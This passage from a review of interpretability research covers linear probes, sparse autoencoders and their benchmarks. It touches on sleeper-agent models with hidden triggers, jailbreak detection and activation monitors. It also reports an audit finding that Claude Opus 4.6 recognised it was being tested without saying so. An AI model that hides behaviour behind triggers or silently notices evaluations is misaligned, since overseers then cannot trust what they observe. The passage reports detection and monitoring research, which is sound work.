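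The researchers then edited the model's internal representation of the board. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the probe's direction for "mine" at that square to the residual stream. They compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. Over 1,000 test cases, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. The earlier study's more complicated method, which used non-linear probes, gave 0.12. Erasing a disc reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

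So adding a probe's weights to the model's activations can work very well, despite the two-neuron example. One plausible reason is that the residual stream has 512 dimensions and the board has only 64 squares, which leaves much more room than two neurons do to represent the features in separate directions.

The edits had to cover several layers to work. Late in the game, the model often finds the legal moves before the layer where it finishes computing the board, so the board doesn't fully explain its moves. Editing still cut errors on those positions from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model seems to use the board alongside some simpler method.

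Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that linear probes can read the board state from layers of Othello-playing models where editing it doesn't change the moves. They edited one layer at a time. In an eight-layer model, editing the middle layers changed the moves, but editing the last two had no effect, although probes there were 99.5% accurate. Presumably the model has already used the board state by then. In a one-layer model, the board state was also linearly readable, but editing it didn't change the moves.

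### Taking a truth probe apart

A model may use a probe's direction without relying on that direction's largest components. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 9B Instruct in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". An existing truth probe, applied to layer 20 of the residual stream, distinguished true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98.

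A sparse autoencoder split the activations into 16,384 latents, each with its own direction. One ranking of the latents was based on how closely each latent's direction aligned with the probe's weights. The other was based on how much a small change in the latent would change the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The top 200 in each ranking had only 22 latents in common, though chance would give about 2.

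The researchers then ablated sets of 16 latents by subtracting their contributions from the residual stream:

| Ablated latents | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen for both alignment and activity | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Most sensitive by gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

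Removing the latents most aligned with the probe changed the probe's output three times as much as removing the latents high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. Removing the aligned latents also took away more than twice as much of the residual stream, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain why fewer answers flipped.

The study's title is stronger than this result justifies. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model uses it to some extent. But the weights alone were not enough to identify the latents that carry the effect. The researchers also used the probe to find the most effective set of latents, this time taking account of how active each latent was.

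These latents seem to push the model towards answering "True" whether or not the statement is true, rather than control whether it answers honestly. In a separate run on 800 statements, ablating the 16 latents that ranked high on both measures changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

These results come from one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task. The choice of probe also matters. The researchers left out a logistic regression probe because its most heavily weighted latents changed almost completely with the strength of regularisation, even though its accuracy hardly changed. This means there is no single set of latents that such a probe relies on.

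### When is reading enough?

Barez and colleagues conclude that probing alone is not mechanistic interpretability, because it doesn't show what the model does with the information it finds. They recommend probes for checking whether information is present, comparing layers, and generating hypotheses to test by intervention. They advise against using probe results to evaluate a model's alignment or safety.

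But a probe that keeps working on new inputs is useful as a detector whether or not the model uses its direction. The same review describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on sleeper agents, models trained to behave badly when a hidden trigger appears. Simple linear probes detected the bad behaviour even though their training examples contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

A probe used as a detector may rely on something that merely accompanies the behaviour in the training examples, and its accuracy can then fall sharply when the inputs change. Shah and colleagues' probes for harmful content, for example, were much less accurate on unfamiliar data. Ablation can't rule out this problem, because a direction that affects behaviour on one set of prompts may still be a poor detector on another. A detector therefore needs testing on inputs unlike those it was trained on, whether or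 not the model uses its direction.

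## Did dictionary learning replace probes?

Training a probe requires labeled examples, so researchers can only probe for features they have already thought of. Dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders (SAEs), removes this limit because it needs no labels. It learns a set of directions, called the dictionary, and researchers then try to work out what each one represents.

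### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of numbers, usually much longer than x and mostly zeros. Each entry in the list is a latent. In the version that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used in *Towards Monosemanticity*, the value of latent i is

f_i = ReLU(e_i · (x − b) + c_i)

where e_i holds the latent's encoder weights, b and c_i are constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as

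x̂ = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

where d_i is a vector of length 1, the direction of latent i. Training adjusts all these weights and constants to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ(f_1 + f_2 + …)

averaged over the data. The first term is the rebuilding error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most latents to zero, and λ sets how much it counts. Some later designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each input.

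*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes an SAE as "a set of linear probes without known labels". The encoder weights e_i read a feature and the decoder vector d_i writes it, so the two can differ, just as a probe's weights differ from the feature's own vector.

The two-neuron example shows what the penalty does. Suppose the decoder already has the right directions for A (0.6, 0.8), B (0.8, 0.6) and C (1, 0). When only B is present, the activations are (0.8, 0.6), and there are at least two exact ways to rebuild them:

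- B at strength 1, for a total of 1
- A at 0.75 and C at 0.35, for a total of 1.10

The first has the lower penalty, and it is correct. But when A and C are both present at strength 1, the activations are (1.6, 0.8). The correct answer has a total strength of 2, while B at 1.33 and C at 0.53 fits equally well with a total of 1.87, so the wrong answer has the lower penalty. This kind of confusion becomes much less likely with many more dimensions and few features present at once. An SAE also has to learn the directions, which is harder than choosing among known ones.

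### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activation vectors, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 latents.

The neurons were hard to interpret. One responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Many latents were much clearer, and some matched no neuron. For example, one latent responded to Hebrew script, which didn't appear in any neuron's top examples.

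The researchers also checked how several latents affected the model's predictions, and the effects fit the interpretations of those latents. This is useful evidence because the SAE's training used only the activations, not their effects on the output.

The same team had tried to prevent superposition by training models in which very few neurons are active at a time, in the extreme case only one. The neurons were still polysemantic. To see why, suppose a model has a single on-or-off neuron and four equally common features that each predict a different next word. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts the next word perfectly when that feature is present and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic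 neuron gives a lower loss, so a feature can fail to have its own neuron even without superposition.

In 2024, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied SAEs with up to 34 million latents to the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent was active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on images of it. Holding this latent at a high value filled the model's responses with references to the bridge, including first-person claims to be the bridge. The researchers had used one method to find a feature without labels, detect it in the model's activations and change the model's behaviour with it.

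### The test on 113 datasets

If a sparse autoencoder's latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, a probe built from a few of them should need less data and pick up fewer accidental patterns than a probe on raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. Their main model was Gemma 2 9B, and they repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

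Their SAE probes work like sparse probes but use latents instead of neurons. They passed the activations at the last token through an SAE, selected the 16 or 128 latents whose mean activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those. They compared these probes with logistic regression on the raw activations and four other methods, including nearest neighbours and a small neural network. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

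With so many SAEs to choose from, some would beat the baselines on the test data by luck. The researchers avoided this with a comparison they call the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they picked whichever method did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without, to test whether SAEs would help someone who already had the other methods.

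With plenty of balanced data, validation picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option slightly lowered average performance. This wasn't surprising, since any advantage should matter more when the data are poor. They therefore tested four harder conditions:

| Condition | What changed | How they compared the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows |
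| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples were positive | Quiver of arrows |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels were flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Covariate shift | Test text was translated or altered, for example with cartoon characters in place of historical figures | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

The last two conditions needed a direct comparison because validation data with wrong labels or from the wrong distribution can't show which method is best. SAE probes gave no average improvement in the first three conditions and did worse than logistic regression in the fourth, which covered eight datasets. In some settings they were chosen during validation for as many as 40 datasets, so they had many chances to improve the results.

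Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes beat the baselines on only 2.2% of datasets. Earlier work at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset, using each latent's maximum activation over all the tokens in a prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues used these maximums on 60 datasets, the win rate rose to 19.6%.

But the SAE probes could now use every token, while the baselines still saw only the last one. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate isn't a good way to even this out, because the residual stream has no privileged basis. Instead, the researchers trained a probe that learns which tokens matter:

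score = Σ a_t (v · x_t), where a_t = exp(q · x_t) / Σ exp(q · x_s)

Here x_t is the activation vector at token t, v reads the feature, and q determines how much weight each token gets. When both the SAE and baseline methods could choose between last-token and all-token probes, the SAE win rate fell from 19.6% to 8.7%, a drop of six or seven of the 60 datasets. *Takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes this as a pattern in which SAEs looked promising at first, but the gains disappeared once the team found a strong baseline.

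### What the latents revealed

One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in a sentence. The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the test sentences into French. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one.

Reducing the probe from eight latents to the most relevant one raised the AUC on French by only 0.024, so the main problem was the "living room" latent itself rather than the irrelevant ones. That latent may still describe the model accurately, even though it suits the task poorly, because the model could well have a separate feature for the English phrase.

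The researchers could diagnose this because they could inspect each latent separately, whereas logistic regression combines everything into one direction. Another latent distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, AI texts more often ended in a full stop, and human texts more often ended in a space. The team made the same discovery with an ordinary probe by running it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it was most active.

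The result most favourable to SAEs came from CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent seemed to respond to bad grammar, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with the labels were in fact ungrammatical. Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority answer differed from the label for about 25% of them. On those mislabelled sentences, the single latent did best, a probe on 128 latents came second, and logistic regression did considerably worse.

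This is weaker evidence than it sounds. With only two possible answers, a classifier that guessed at random would be right on half of the mislabelled sentences, while one that had learned the faulty labels perfectly would be wrong on all of them. Across all the sentences, the three methods matched the corrected labels about equally often, so the latent must have done worse than the others on the sentences that were correctly labelled from the start.

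### Is probing a fair test?

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure in March 2025 on a more practical task, detecting harmful requests. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B and tested them on requests containing unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one for synonyms of words in a dangerous instruction.

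Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 latents together could, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations also did worse than one on the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

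Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, argued in a discussion of these results that such experiments don't test whether SAEs decompose activations well. Even a perfect decomposition might not produce probes that generalise better, because a classifier using a few sensible concepts won't necessarily beat one using everything. Kantamneni and colleagues accept a version of this point, noting that even the true features might give only a mild advantage.

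Nanda replied that the size of the gap still counted against SAEs. He would have been happy with SAEs performing slightly worse than linear probes, but a large gap suggested to him that they hadn't found the right concepts. He added that this was one of several disappointing results, and that the best applications of SAEs he had seen were in discovery and hypothesis generation.

Marks thought the most promising use of dictionary learning was removing something from a model's reasoning without labelled examples of it. He and his colleagues had trained a classifier to predict people's professions from biographies in which profession and gender were perfectly confounded. They then found the latents related to gender and switched them off, which made the classifier rely on profession instead. A probe for gender would have needed examples that separated gender from profession. But deleting gendered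 words from the biographies also worked well, which Marks acknowledged made the result less impressive.

### Evidence from 2026

Linear probes also have weaknesses. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested whether probes and SAEs can handle new combinations of familiar concepts. If concept 1 appears in training only alongside concept 2, a probe for concept 1 can rely on traces of concept 2, and it may fail when concept 1 appears with concept 3 instead.

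The experiments used synthetic activations with known directions. When an algorithm was given these directions and searched for the best sparse combination separately for each input, it classified new combinations with about 97% accuracy, even with 10,000 concepts. With up to 500 concepts, a version that had to learn the directions reached 92%, compared with 83% for linear probes. With many more concepts, it learned poor directions and was less accurate than the probes.

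SAEs offered no consistent advantage over probes at any size. Replacing an SAE's encoder with the slower search while keeping its directions hardly helped, so the directions were the main problem.

There is much less evidence that this matters in real models. On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma 2 2B, the slower method averaged 95.8%, linear probes 95.6% and SAEs 94.6%. None of these datasets tests new combinations of concepts, and the researchers knew of no public benchmark that does.

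SAEs did better at steering. They lost to simple baselines on AxBench, a 2025 benchmark that uses a language model to judge whether steered text is fluent, follows the instruction and includes a chosen concept. Jørgensen and Hansen thought this was largely because the latents were poorly labeled. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept the best matches.

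Steering with these latents came close to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but still did worse than prompting the model. Randomly chosen latents with their existing automatic labels did about as poorly as in the original benchmark, so the choice and labelling of latents made a large difference. But this method needs labelled data, which removes some of the appeal of SAEs. It also selects the concepts on which SAEs do well. Prompting also scored higher on these concepts, possibly because the labels were simpler.

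*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes a problem with how researchers evaluate SAEs. In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at certain tokens, so a single direction can account for 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score even if it does badly on everything else. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the error on the rest is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported error. For Qwen 2.5 7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

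This dominant direction also distorts ablation results. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starting points and ranked the latents by how much removing each one damaged the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Each SAE had built the dominant direction from a different group of latents, whose other components cancelled out. Removing one latent broke the cancellation and badly damaged the predictions. A large ablation effect can therefore come from the way an SAE splits up the activations, even if the latent doesn't correspond to a feature of the model.

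The proposed remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. But only 44–68% of the whole dictionary recurred, so much of what an SAE finds still depends on its random starting point. Massive activations probably don't explain the poor results on the 113 datasets, because Gemma 2 9B was one of the least affected models.

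### How researchers changed their priorities

Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably invested too much in them. Their team therefore gave SAE research a lower priority, but kept SAEs as a tool, especially for investigating puzzling behaviour. They were surprised by how well linear probes worked, and suggested using them as monitors that need little compute to detect unsafe behaviour in frontier models. Nanda, who had once been more excited about looking for neurons, later called himself "a big convert to probes".

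In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and others on the team described a broader change in their work, away from ambitious reverse engineering and towards solving specific safety problems, with measurable tests of progress.

Anthropic put more effort into turning activations directly into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together, one to describe an activation vector in words and the other to rebuild the vector from that description. Like an SAE, this method needs no labels and can reveal something unexpected, but nobody has to work out what each latent means. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it found cases where the model recognised that it was being tested without saying so. Training rewards accurate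 rebuilding but doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted its focus from decomposing models completely to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring their activations matters more. Anthropic already runs monitors in production based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

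Work on linear methods and SAEs also continues. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a technique that uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson reported early results on SAEs that average activations over a whole conversation turn. In November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues argued in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* for going back to neurons, which they found to be sparse and easy to describe concisely.
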